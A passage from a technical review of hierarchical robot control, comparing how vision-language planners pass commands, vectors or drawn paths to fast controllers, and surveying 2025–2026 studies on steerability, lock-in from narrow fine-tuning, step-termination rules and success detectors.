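With a vector interface, the large model processes the images and the instruction, then passes numbers computed inside it, rather than a sentence, to the small network.

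Figure's *Helix* controls the upper body of a humanoid robot, with 35 values for the wrists, fingers, torso and head. Its two networks run at the same time, each on its own processor inside the robot:

1. A vision-language model with 7 billion parameters processes an image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the instruction. It condenses everything into one vector, seven to nine times a second.
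2. The software keeps the latest vector in shared memory.
3. A transformer with 80 million parameters combines that vector with the newest image and outputs commands 200 times a second.

Each vector is therefore used for roughly 25 commands. The small network also outputs an estimate of how much of the task it has completed, and this estimate determines when it stops.

The vector is always slightly out of date, because the large model needs time to compute it. To prepare for this, Figure gave the large model an older image than the small one during training, with a gap equal to the real delay. It trained both networks together on about 500 hours of recordings and used errors in the movement to adjust the large model too. Driess and colleagues had blocked this flow of gradients to protect the language model's knowledge. Figure's announcement gives no measurement of whether Helix lost any of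 that knowledge.

The announcement says the robots picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects, but it provides videos and no success rates, trial counts or comparisons with other methods. In the best-known video, two robots put away groceries together. Each instruction covered a single step, such as handing a bag of cookies to the robot on the right, so Helix did not divide the task into steps itself.

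NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) describes a similar model. Its vision-language model, with 1.34 billion parameters, runs ten times a second, and its action network produces 120 actions a second by flow matching. The action network receives a sequence of vectors, including 64 for each camera image, rather than one summary vector, so its attention layers can draw on different parts of the scene at each stage of the calculation. NVIDIA took the vectors from a middle layer of the language model because this was faster and gave higher success rates than using the final layer. It also kept the language part of the vision-language model fixed during training.

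NVIDIA compared GR00T N1 with Diffusion Policy on 13 real tasks with a humanoid robot, nearly all with ten trials each. The tasks included placing objects in containers, closing drawers and passing parts to another robot. GR00T N1's average success rate was 76.8%, and Diffusion Policy's was 46.4%. With a tenth of the training recordings, the averages were 42.6% and 10.2%. With about 125 trials per model, the gap is far too large to be chance. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the two-speed design itself, because GR00T N1 had also been trained on human videos, simulations and other robots, and Diffusion Policy had not.

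One observation suggests that training on narrow data can make a model lose skills. Before its final training, GR00T N1 could pick up an apple on its left, pass it to its right hand and put it in a basket. The recordings for the final training showed only the right hand in use, and afterwards the model failed at this task. NVIDIA describes GR00T N1 as suited mainly to short tabletop tasks.

These two models divide the work by speed, and a person or another model still has to supply the instruction. Neither plans the way Hi Robot does, because the large network never outputs the next step in words. NVIDIA contrasts GR00T N1 with systems that put a separate planner above a controller.

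HiRT, which came before both, also condenses the large model's output into one vector. Its tests show how using an outdated vector affects success. When the large model ran at every step, HiRT succeeded on 94.2% of familiar tasks but made only about two decisions a second. When the large model ran at every sixth step, HiRT made 13 decisions a second, but success fell to 63.4%. Zhang and colleagues had trained the small network with vectors from randomly chosen earlier images to get it used to delay. Without that training, success at the higher speed was 52.2%.

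### A path drawn on the image: HAMSTER

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *HAMSTER*, used a planner that draws. From one camera image and an instruction, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters outputs a list of points, each with a position in the image and a note of whether the gripper is open or closed. An invented example, with positions measured as fractions of the image's width and height from the top left corner, might be:

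(0.30, 0.45, open), (0.30, 0.70, closed), (0.65, 0.40, closed), (0.65, 0.62, open)

The gripper moves down to an object on the left, grips it, carries it up and to the right, and lets go. Software draws this path on the controller's camera image as a line that changes colour from start to finish, with circles where the gripper opens or closes. The controller, a smaller network that also uses depth measurements, follows the line and works out the distances, which a flat drawing can't show. The planner runs only once or a few times per attempt, so its size hardly affects the robot's speed.

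The main argument for this interface is that the planner can learn from data collected elsewhere. Software can extract a path from any recording in which it can locate the gripper, including simulations and videos of other robots, and in principle from videos of human hands. The planner trained on 770,000 examples of pointing at places in images, 320,000 simulated paths and 110,000 paths from other laboratories' robots, none of them from the test robot's surroundings. Only the controller needed recordings from the test robot, and 320 were enough.

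A flat policy benefited much less from the same simulated recordings. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA on them before the real ones, it scored 0.54 on six basic tasks, against 0.58 without the simulation. The test was small, but the result fits their explanation that simulated joint movements match a real robot's poorly, whereas a drawn path looks much the same in simulation and reality.

The real-robot evaluation covered 74 tasks and 222 trials, with changes in lighting, wording, objects and table texture. HAMSTER did better than OpenVLA in every category, but the size of its lead is less clear. The lead is 20 percentage points, a relative gain of 50%, in the paper's summary, while in the results section HAMSTER's score is more than double OpenVLA's. When the camera was moved, OpenVLA's score fell from 0.60 to 0.23 over ten trials, and HAMSTER's fell from 0.83 to 0.73. A version of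 HAMSTER that gave the controller the path as a separate image, so that the line did not cover the scene, scored 1.00 before the move and 0.98 after it.

### What each interface can and cannot express

The table compares the systems. For Helix, GR00T N1 and HiRT, the "planner" is the slow network, which supplies information about the scene and the instruction but does not choose steps.

| System | Planner | Planner speed | What it passes | Controller speed | Evidence |
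|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | PaliGemma, 3 billion parameters | Once a second, or when the user speaks | A short command | Up to 50 actions a second | Published trials on real robots, 20 per task and method |
| π0.5 | The same network as the controller | Slower than the controller | A short command | 50 actions a second | Published trials in unfamiliar homes, 10 per task |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | About once per step | An instruction, which the controller breaks down further | Writes notes between movements | Published trials on eight long tasks |
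| Helix | 7 billion parameters | 7 to 9 times a second | One vector | 200 commands a second | Company videos |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion parameters | 10 times a second | A sequence of vectors | 120 actions a second | Published trials on 13 real tasks, and a model anyone can download |
| HiRT | 7 billion parameters | Once every few controller steps | One vector | About 10 decisions a second | Published trials, 20 per real task |
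| HAMSTER | 13 billion parameters | Once or a few times per attempt | A path in the image | Many steps per path | Published trials on 74 real tasks |

Helix is the only system whose evidence comes entirely from company demonstrations. Developers tested the other systems themselves, each on its own robots and tasks, so the success rates are not a fair basis for ranking the interfaces.

Suppose a robot has to put a full mug on a shelf without spilling it, and there are two mugs on the table. "Pick up the mug" does not identify which one, and "pick up the blue mug" does not specify where to grip it or how fast to lift. A longer instruction could add these details, but the controller can only use them if its training data described movements that precisely. Gemini Robotics 1.5 partly avoids this problem by having the controller write narrower instructions for itself.

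A path shows which mug to pick up and the route to the shelf, but not that the mug must stay upright, how hard to squeeze it, or how far away the shelf is. Li and colleagues list force and rotation among the things a path cannot convey.

A vector could contain all of this, because training the two networks together can produce whatever numbers reduce the error. But people can't read those numbers, so when the mug tips over they can't easily tell whether the large model failed to detect that it was full or the small one moved badly. The failure table for Gemini Robotics 1.5 was possible because every instruction was a sentence that somebody could check.

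The interfaces also go out of date at different rates. If someone pushes the mug aside, the instruction "pick up the blue mug" is still correct, and the controller can find the mug in the next image. A drawn path leads to the mug's old position until the planner draws a new one. The effect of an outdated vector depends on what it encodes, but HiRT's results suggest it can reduce performance a lot.

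Text also lets researchers replace one layer and keep the other. Shi et al. and Black et al. could put a person or a GPT model in the planner's place and measure the difference. A path also allows this, since a person can draw one by hand. With a vector, a new large model would produce numbers that the old controller was never trained on, so the developers would have to retrain at least part of the system.

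## 2025–2026: tests of whether the controller follows the planner

Even when a planner chooses the right step and states it clearly, the robot can do something else. Hi Robot's tests showed little sign of this, but its controller had been trained on the tasks tested. From late 2025, researchers tested controllers on commands that differed from the training data, and many robots repeated what they had learned instead.

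Steerability tests measure how reliably a controller's behaviour changes when the command changes. Researchers keep the scene fixed and change only the command. With a red and a blue mug on the table, a steerable controller picks up whichever one the command names. A controller that always takes the red mug scores 100% if the testers only ask for red. Huang, Shao and colleagues point out in *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) that many benchmarks have this flaw, because they vary the background or the objects' positions but reuse the instructions from training.

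### Scenes that give the task away

Most developers of vision-language-action models report scores on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four groups of ten tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and good models succeed in more than 90% of trials. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved by amounts too small to see. When the scene alone identifies the task, a controller can score well by recognising the scene and replaying a movement.

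Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed LIBERO in seven ways and tested ten models. Rewording the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points, the second smallest drop of the seven. Moving the camera cost about 62 points. The small drop could mean that the models understood the new wording, so the researchers ran two further tests:

- They deleted the instruction. A version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous values did about as well as before on the Object tasks, and its success fell sharply only on the Long ones.
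- They changed the target. Instead of the alphabet soup, the instruction asked for the tomato sauce, which stood in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly every recorded attempt the robot went for the original object.

Zhou and colleagues saw similar behaviour. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement. When they removed the target bottle, the gripper still closed where the bottle usually stood. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction combined the two tasks. A planner might avoid this failure by giving the commands one at a time, but it can't help a controller that makes the same movement whatever the command.

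At least one of these models does use language when the task requires it. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a test that replaced every instruction with a generic phrase such as "do something". A policy based on π0 still succeeded in 96.2% of trials on the Object tasks but in only 5.4% on the Goal tasks. The ten Goal tasks share one scene, so only the instruction distinguishes them, and this policy had learned to use it there. Fei and colleagues found no such drop on the Goal tasks, so models differ. The most likely explanation is that a controller learns to use words only as far as its training data require, and the data often require little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training sets for these models in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

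### "Grasp the screw"

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) shows how a controller can fail to carry out a good planner's commands. The task was to put a screw on a plate. The planner, Google's Gemini 3.0, could issue only subtask commands, and it began with "grasp the screw". The robot picked up a toy corn cob. The planner correctly identified the mistake, told the robot to release the corn, and repeated "grasp the screw". The robot picked up the corn again, and then a mushroom twice. The planner was right every time, but it had no other kind of command to direct the robot to the screw.

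The controller had trained on Bridge, a public collection of tabletop recordings in which the word "screw" never appears. It could probably have gripped the screw, since it had gripped many small objects, but it did not connect the name to the thing. The remedy was to train it on several types of command, so that the planner could describe the same movement without the name. With a person acting as planner, each type had its own strengths:

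| Type of command | Example | Where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task or subtask | "reach for the carrot" | Familiar objects, though never the best type in any test |
| Motion | "move left" | Tasks about left, right and relative position |
| Point or path in the image | "grasp at" a pixel position | Objects whose names were not in the training data |

The controller also learned commands that mix these types. Software located the objects and the gripper in the existing videos, and a language model split each recording into subtasks and rewrote each subtask in every style. This turned 38,000 task labels into nearly two million commands without any new demonstrations. In training, each moment of a recording was paired with one of its commands, chosen at random.

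The controller followed the motion commands loosely. When told to "move left" with an empty gripper, the robot usually moved left and down towards something it could pick up. This makes vague commands useful, but if two objects lie to the left, the robot may go for either one.

A person directed the robot through nearly all the tasks using every type of command, changing the command at most once every two seconds. Chen and colleagues then replaced the person with each of two models. They trained the first, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, to write a short explanation and then a command. They gave the second, Gemini 3.0, a description of each command type and its weaknesses, as well as the images and commands so far. This let Gemini recognize when one type had failed and try another. In one run, a pointing command sent the arm to the wrong banana, so Gemini switched to "move right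 and down to the banana on the right".

| System | Single tasks, success | Multi-step tasks, progress |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, no planner | 50.5% | 48% |
| π0.5, no planner | 61.3% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.0, subtask commands only | not tested | 64% |
| Planner with all command types | 84.6% | 84% |

The first column shows results with the trained planner, and the second shows results with Gemini. More command types raised the result on the multi-step tasks by 20 points, about three standard errors. On the screw task, progress rose from 30% to 80%. On the single tasks, the strongest earlier method, a model that reasons in words before each action, scored 77.5%, and the lead over it is small enough to be chance.

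Most of the remaining failures occurred because the planner predicted poorly how the controller would respond to a command. For example, the planner might name the correct next step, but the robot would pick up the object it had just put down. A command to move away without grasping would have worked better, but the planner rarely issued one. Chen and colleagues also warn that the method needs varied recordings and would not work well on LIBERO, whose demonstrations of each task are nearly identical.

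### A controller that can do without the plan

The controller in the screw task could not interpret its command. In other systems, the controller can succeed without the plan, because it often also receives the planner's internal vectors for the camera images and the user's instruction. If these vectors are enough to predict the demonstrated movement, training does not push the controller to use the plan.

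Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, measured this in a hierarchical system that they built from π0.5. Its planner writes a list of waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position for the arm, an open or closed gripper, and the number of steps to get there. The action expert then works through the list. To see whether the targets mattered, the researchers erased them by setting each one to the arm's current position. They kept the images, the instruction and the starting noise the same, and calculated

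*S* = (typical change in the actions when the target changes) / (typical change when only the starting noise changes)

Erasing the target changed the movement far less than a new draw of random noise did (*S* = 0.6%). Swapping the camera image gave an *S* of 281%, and swapping the instruction gave 158%. On LIBERO's Long tasks, the robot succeeded in 91.0% of 500 trials with the plan and in just as many with every target erased. Without the erased-target trials, the success rate would have suggested that the controller was following the plan.

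The obvious fix, feeding the target into every layer of the action expert as a displacement from the current position, made the system much worse. In a demonstration, the displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the network has to predict. If the arm must travel 8 centimetres in eight steps, the network can output 1 centimetre per step and hardly use the images. The robot then followed its targets closely but could not correct small errors, and it ran out of time on most tasks.

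Xie and colleagues kept the direct route and added three restrictions:

1. The target has an effect only in the early rounds of denoising, which settle the rough direction. Its weight is (*t* − 0.2)/0.3, limited to the range from 0 to 1, where *t* runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished movement. The images then determine the fine detail.
2. In training, software adds random error to the target, so the network has to check it against the images.
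3. In 15% of training examples, software removes the target altogether.

| Version | *S* when the target is erased | Response to a new camera image, compared with the original | Success, Long tasks | Points lost when targets are erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 |
| Target in every layer | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 |
| Target in every layer, with restrictions | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 |

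The middle version used a slower planner than the other two. The gain from 91.0% to 96.2% is more than three standard errors, but the researchers trained each version only once. On a real two-armed robot, success rose from 46 to 51 of 60 trials, which could be chance. Even the repaired system succeeded in about 89% of simulated trials with its targets erased, so for these tasks the plan mostly duplicates information available to the controller from the images and the instruction.

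The same study made planning faster. The original planner produced its waypoints one number at a time and took 1.1 seconds to plan about half a second of movement. Producing a whole waypoint at once cut this to 0.125 seconds, and the arms were then moving 66% of the time, up from 29%.

A simpler protection is to withhold the user's request from the controller, as π0.5 and the system with several command types do, so that the controller has to get the goal from the planner's command. But the controller still receives the images, and the LIBERO tests suggest that in a familiar scene it can act on these alone and ignore the command.

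### A flat path for a movement in three dimensions

A controller can also follow a plan faithfully and go to the wrong place if the plan is missing information. HAMSTER's planner draws a path on the camera image, so the path has no depth. Many newer controllers work on a point cloud, a set of points in space that software computes from a depth camera. To use a drawn path, the software gives each point on it the depth of the surface the camera sees at that pixel.

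Suppose a camera hangs 1 metre above a table, and the gripper should carry a cup 20 centimetres above the surface. At one point on the path, the camera's line of sight runs half a metre sideways for every metre down, so the gripper should be 0.8 metres below the camera and 0.4 metres to the side. But the software finds the table at that pixel and places the point 1 metre down and 0.5 metres to the side, which is 20 centimetres too low and 10 centimetres too far out. *3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "graffiti effect" because the path sticks to the surfaces in the scene like paint.

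Their planner outputs a depth for every point. It takes a colour image and a depth image, and in training it also reconstructs the full depth image, which keeps the network from losing depth information. The researchers compared the two kinds of path using the same controller and demonstrations.

| Test | Controller alone | With flat path | With 3D path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, nothing changed | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
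| Simulation, average over all changes | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Real robot, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real robot, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
| Real robot, picking and placing | 30% | 46% | 62% |

The flat path did worse than no plan in the unchanged simulation and in pouring. Pouring depends on the height of the cup, which a flat path leaves out. The real-robot figures are partial scores, averaged over 25 attempts, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. When Hwang and colleagues applied every change to the simulation at once, both kinds of path scored 7.2%, probably because the planner could no longer find the right object.

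### How narrow training locks a controller in

Developers usually adapt a general controller to a new job by training it further on a small set of recordings. If every recording has the same command, the model can learn to ignore the words, as Driess and colleagues had warned. Huang and colleagues at Stanford call this lock-in and distinguish two forms. In concept lock-in, the robot keeps going for the object it trained on. After 80 recordings of "put bread on plate", it may still take the bread when told to take the apple. In spatial lock-in, it keeps going to the same place, for example to the right-hand cup when told to go to the left one. Google DeepMind's study of hierarchical systems by Hu, Shridhar and colleagues also measured what controllers lose through narrow fine-tuning.

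Huang and colleagues traced the two forms of lock-in to different parts of the model. In one, the image encoder drifted away from what it had learned in pretraining during ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on "stack blue block on green block", the instruction "stack green block on blue block" hardly changed which parts of the image the network attended to. In the other, spatial lock-in, the denoising process pulled the movement towards the trained side.

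Their method, DeLock, has one remedy for each. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the image encoder's weights close to their original values. When the robot runs, the action network computes each denoising step twice, once with the trained command and once with the new one, and exaggerates the difference:

*v* = *v*(trained) + *w* × (*v*(new) − *v*(trained))

Suppose the trained command gives a sideways velocity of +1.0, to the right, and the new command "left" gives +0.7, still to the right. With *w* = 5, the result is 1.0 + 5 × (−0.3) = −0.5, and the arm goes left. The researchers started from π0.5 and ran 20 trials on each of seven tasks with new commands:

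| What the new command changed | Both remedies | Penalty only | Exaggeration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object (three tasks) | 55 of 60 | 50 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| The place (three tasks) | 38 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The label on a door (one task) | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Protecting the image encoder was nearly enough for new objects. New places needed both remedies, because exaggeration works only if the two commands still produce different movements. Exaggeration also needs a trained command to steer away from, which is easy to choose when there is only one but harder when the controller was fine-tuned on dozens of jobs.

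### Will better controllers remove the problem?

One response is that these weaknesses are specific to the controllers of 2024 and 2025, and that larger models trained on more varied data will follow commands without special remedies. Physical Intelligence's models, now at π0.7, give this view some support. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of trials, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded. Fei and colleagues also raised one model's average across all seven kinds of change from 67.9% to 79.5% by training it on 20,000 more varied demonstrations. By October 2026, a newer controller in *RoboSeed* (2026) had reached 80% on LIBERO-Plus without training on the benchmark's changes, and 84% on the reworded instructions.

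The 84% score is weak evidence of steerability, though. Rewording an instruction doesn't change the task, so a robot that ignores the words can pass. *RoboSeed* cautions that the score does not show that the model understands all variations in language. Swapping the target, as in the soup and tomato sauce test, would be more informative.

In a more direct test, Huang and colleagues compared their method with a version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned on far more recordings. That version succeeded in 36 of 40 trials with new object words. When asked for the left cup instead of the right, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, about the rate expected from picking a cup at random. It never opened the door with the correct label. The extra data had taught it the names of objects, but it still could not follow every kind of instruction.

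The results from Chen and colleagues also suggest that the commands in the training data matter more than the base model. Without a planner, π0.5 scored 11 points higher than OpenVLA on the single tasks. Once both had trained on the varied commands and were paired with a planner, they scored 83.7% and 84.6%. Each pair of systems had learned from the same robot recordings.

Even a strong controller may stop following new commands after fine-tuning. π0.5 was already among the strongest when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it, and 80 to 100 recordings of a single command were enough to lock it into that command.

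## 2026: deciding when a step is finished and recovering when it fails

Even when a controller follows its commands, something has to stop it when a step is done and detect when a step has failed. In a Google DeepMind study of hierarchical systems, Hu and colleagues measured how much these decisions matter by changing one part of a system at a time and running 200 trials on every task.

### One control loop, tested part by part

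Hu and colleagues describe all such systems with a single loop:

1. Software takes a camera image and, in some versions, adds a written description of it.
2. It stores the result in a memory of earlier steps.
3. The planner receives the memory and the user's instruction and writes one command.
4. The controller acts on that command until the termination rule stops it, and the loop returns to step 1.

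In symbols, the probability that the robot takes action *a* is

π(*a* | *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *I*) = ∫ π_C(*a* | *o*ₜ, *l*) × π_P(*l* | mem(φ(*o*₁)…φ(*o*ₜ)), *I*) d*l*

where π_C is the controller, π_P the planner, *I* the instruction, *l* a command and *o*ₜ the latest observation. The function φ produces the description, mem selects what the memory keeps, and the integral adds up over every command the planner might write. As in π0.5, the instruction reaches the controller only through the command. The same is true of the memory, so a controller that dropped a cup ten seconds ago has no record of it.

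The main tests used a simulated two-armed ALOHA robot and three kinds of task. Short tasks resemble a single training recording, such as putting a banana in a bowl. Long tasks chain several of these, such as putting a red cup into a green cup and then a cube into the red cup. Reasoning tasks state the goal indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl", meaning the lime. Each kind has five tasks, and every simulated figure comes from 1,000 trials of up to two minutes, with a standard error of one or two points.

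| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Real robot, fruit placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

All three systems used the same controller. The naive hierarchy used raw images, a timer and a planner that answered without reasoning first, and it had no memory. The best hierarchy combined the strongest option for each part. The naive planner added nothing on short tasks and 15 points on long ones. The best design added another 27 points on long tasks, so most of the gain there came from how the two layers were connected.

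### Planner size matters less than the controller

When Hu and colleagues tested a single component, they kept the others at their defaults: Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on as the planner, a 3-billion-parameter controller, an eight-second timer, scene descriptions that included contact data, and a three-step memory.

| Part changed | Version | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
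| Planner | Flash-Lite | 70.5% | 48.7% | 58.5% |
| | Flash-Lite, with reasoning | 74.4% | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| | Flash | 72.6% | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| | Flash, with reasoning (default) | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| | Pro, with reasoning | 70.1% | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Controller | 1 billion parameters | 63.4% | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| | 1 billion, fine-tuned in the simulator | 54.6% | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| | 3 billion parameters (default) | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |

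Reasoning before answering helped both planners that could also run without it. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models, gained the most, at 17 points on reasoning tasks. Flash gained less than one point on those tasks but five on long ones. Once it reasoned first, Flash-Lite scored at least as well as Pro, so model size made little difference. Hu and colleagues suggest that these tasks need no more knowledge than a small model has, and that a larger one might help with something unfamiliar, such as a new coffee machine. The study tested only general-purpose planners, so it does not contradict Google DeepMind's earlier finding that planners trained on robot data do better.

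The controller mattered much more. Tripling its size added 11 points on long tasks and 12 on short ones, which Hu and colleagues attribute largely to better instruction following. Fine-tuning the small controller on demonstrations from the test simulator cut success on long tasks from 41.3% to 7.5%. The researchers think the controller became less responsive to changes in wording, the same loss that the lock-in experiments produced with a single repeated command.

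### Timer, time estimate or success detector

Hu and colleagues compared three rules for deciding when a step is finished: a timer, a success detector (here a vision-language model), and a time estimate that the planner gives with each command.

| Termination rule | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's time estimate | 72.2% | 43.5% | 72.3% |
| Timer, eight seconds | 75.8% | 52.4% | 72.6% |
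| Success detector | 74.7% | 57.4% | 80.9% |

The time estimate did worst on long tasks, probably because a learned controller takes a different amount of time on each attempt. A timer works reasonably well if the interval is right. With long intervals, the robot wastes time after finishing a step and then runs out of its two minutes. Very short intervals improve results slightly but require many more runs of the planner. Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds. Several designs try to avoid fixed intervals, including *Critic in the Loop* (2026), which argues that they make execution rigid.

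The detector clearly beats the timer on reasoning tasks, but its lead on long tasks is less certain. The study's table on memory length gives the default system 58.2% on long tasks, while the other tables give it 52.4%. If 58.2% is right, the timer did as well as the detector on those tasks. Flash-Lite with reasoning has the same figure and standard error, which suggests a copying error, but the neighbouring entries in the memory table are also close to 58%, so the tables alone don't show which figure is correct.

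This detector also received the simulator's own record of which objects were touching, which no real robot has. Under its prompt, a "pick up" command has succeeded only if the object touches the gripper and not the table, a condition that is hard to verify from a camera image.

### What detector errors cost

Suppose a task has five steps, each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, and the robot may retry each step once. Without retries the whole task succeeds in 59% of runs, and with a perfect detector in 95%. Now let the detector pass half of all failures as successes. A step then succeeds if the first attempt works, or if it fails, the detector notices and the second attempt works:

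0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.945

Over five steps this gives 75%. With the faulty detector, retries achieve less than half of their possible gain, even though it never labels a real success as a failure.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of detection errors by randomly corrupting 10%, 30% and 50% of their detector's outputs. At 10%, the system did no worse. At higher rates, false reports of success, which Inner Monologue's detector was designed to avoid, became very damaging, while missed successes did only moderate harm.

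They caution that the second result depends on how they added the errors. The errors in each check were independent, so a detector that missed a finished step would probably recognise it a moment later. Real errors tend to have persistent causes, such as a gripper blocking the camera's view of the cup. Suppose a detector misses a finished step 30% of the time. If its errors are independent, it misses the step three times in a row in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of cases. If a blocked view causes the error, the second and third checks fail too, so it misses the step three times in a row in 30% of cases. In a five-step task, the detector misses at least one step three times in a row in 13% of runs with independent errors and 83% with persistent ones. The robot then repeats a finished action or waits, and may run out of time.

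Persistent errors also make it harder for the planner to correct a false report of success. If a missed grasp looks successful from the camera's position, a planner using the same image is likely to make the same mistake as the detector.

Detectors without simulator data are often wrong in these cases. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them with real robots. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The models did very well when an object's visible movement showed whether the attempt had succeeded. When success depended on contact between parts, they were close to guessing, and none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. Models fine-tuned to detect robot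 failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models, whereas training on robot data helped planners.

Some goals are even harder to check. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot can make all the right washing movements without getting the cup clean, so cleanliness needs its own test. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined 500 episodes flagged as successful in each of two simulated tasks. In the object-transfer task, 238 of the 500 had actually failed, and in the insertion task, 159 had. The simulations varied the objects' position and friction, so these shares may differ for real robots.

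Developers can reduce the harm by asking the detector fewer and easier questions. The system in *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) combines three measures:

- It asks whether a state holds, such as "the cup is on the shelf", instead of whether the robot has performed an action.
- It checks only the final state before the robot drives somewhere else, and skips intermediate states that are hard to judge from an image.
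- Signals from the gripper and arm trigger each check, so the detector does not run at regular intervals while nothing has changed.

If the detector does not confirm success, the controller continues until a time limit.

Another option is to train the detector as part of the controller. *H-WM* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a token to the part of the network that processes images and the command, and a small classifier uses that token to predict whether the step is finished. If it is, the system starts the next step. On five tasks about twice as long as the standard LIBERO ones, π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.4% of trials, compared with 26.8% when it received subtask commands in words and 64.8% with the full system. The full system also gave the controller a symbolic description of each step and a prediction of how the finished scene should look, so the result does not show how much the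 classifier contributed.

### What information the planner receives

Adding some kinds of text to camera images helped the planner in tests by Hu and colleagues, even though the images in principle contain most of what a planner needs. With images alone, the system succeeded on 38.8% of long tasks. Having the planner's model describe the scene first did not help (35.7%). When the model first located the objects and drew boxes around them, success rose to 47.9%. Contact data from the simulator raised it to 52.4%. The researchers suspect that vision-language models attend less to images as tasks get harder, so facts written as text have more effect. Boxes made no difference on reasoning tasks, where the hard part is working out which object the user means.

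Giving the planner a longer record of the current attempt made little difference. Success on long tasks was between 57.8% and 59.9% whether it received one step, five steps or the whole episode. The disputed result for the default of three steps is either in line with these or, at 52.4%, oddly below all of them. Summarising the current attempt did not help either.

Summaries of earlier attempts improved success rates. The researchers ran the system ten times on a task and had a model condense the records into two or three short points about what the controller could and could not do. Success on reasoning tasks rose from 72.6% to 80.3%. On long tasks it reached 60.0%, a gain of about eight points or two, depending on which of the two figures for the default setup is right. The notes give the planner some information the control loop otherwise lacks about which commands the controller can carry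 out, but the planner benefits only after ten practice runs of the task.

### Does the result hold for other models?

Hu and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a different planner (Qwen3-VL, a family of open vision-language models), a different controller (π0.5) and three tasks adapted from LIBERO. In one task, the robot had to put "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" into a basket, then the drink for cereal. Each task had 150 trials.

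| Comparison | Version | Success |
|---|---|---|
| System | Flat policy | 43.3% |
| | Naive hierarchy | 70.0% |
| | Best hierarchy | 83.8% |
| Planner size | 4 billion parameters | 76.0% |
| | 8 billion | 70.7% |
| | 32 billion | 73.3% |
| Controller | π0.5 | 73.3% |
| | π0.5 fine-tuned on one instruction | 32.0% |

The systems ranked in the same order, making the planner eight times as large gave no consistent gain, and narrow fine-tuning again did the most damage.

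A near-perfect controller did not make up for a planner with poor information. To test whether better controllers would make the design of the upper layer unimportant, the researchers replaced the learned controller with a script that used the simulator's data and almost perfectly carried out any command it recognised. With the full hierarchy, the system succeeded on about 95% of a set of hard long tasks. Removing parts of the hierarchy, such as the scene description or the memory, lowered success, in the worst case to almost zero.

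The script exaggerates the effect somewhat because it does nothing when it cannot find a known verb and noun in the command, whereas a learned controller would usually attempt something. The result applies to controllers that are excellent at short steps but cannot handle a whole task. Hu and colleagues note that a controller that could complete any task from the instruction alone would hardly need a planner.

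The study has other limits. The scene descriptions and the detector in the best simulated system used contact data that a real robot would not have. The real-robot version did without this data and still placed the most fruit, though in a very small test. All the scenes were static, and the study did not count the time the planner takes to answer. This favours frequent planning and long reasoning, because the delays they cause do no harm when nothing moves in the meantime.

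### Memory on tasks that last minutes

The camera could see almost everything in Hu and colleagues' tabletop tasks, which may explain why memory of the current attempt did not help. In *τ0-VLA*, Cai, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested tasks of 13 to 25 steps on a wheeled humanoid made by Agibot. They gave the same controller either the whole instruction or one subtask command at a time from a planner, and ran ten trials of each.

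| Task | Steps | Flat policy | With planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 25 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Prepare ingredients | 14 | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 22 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Make milk tea | 13 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **All** | | **27.5%** | **45.0%** |

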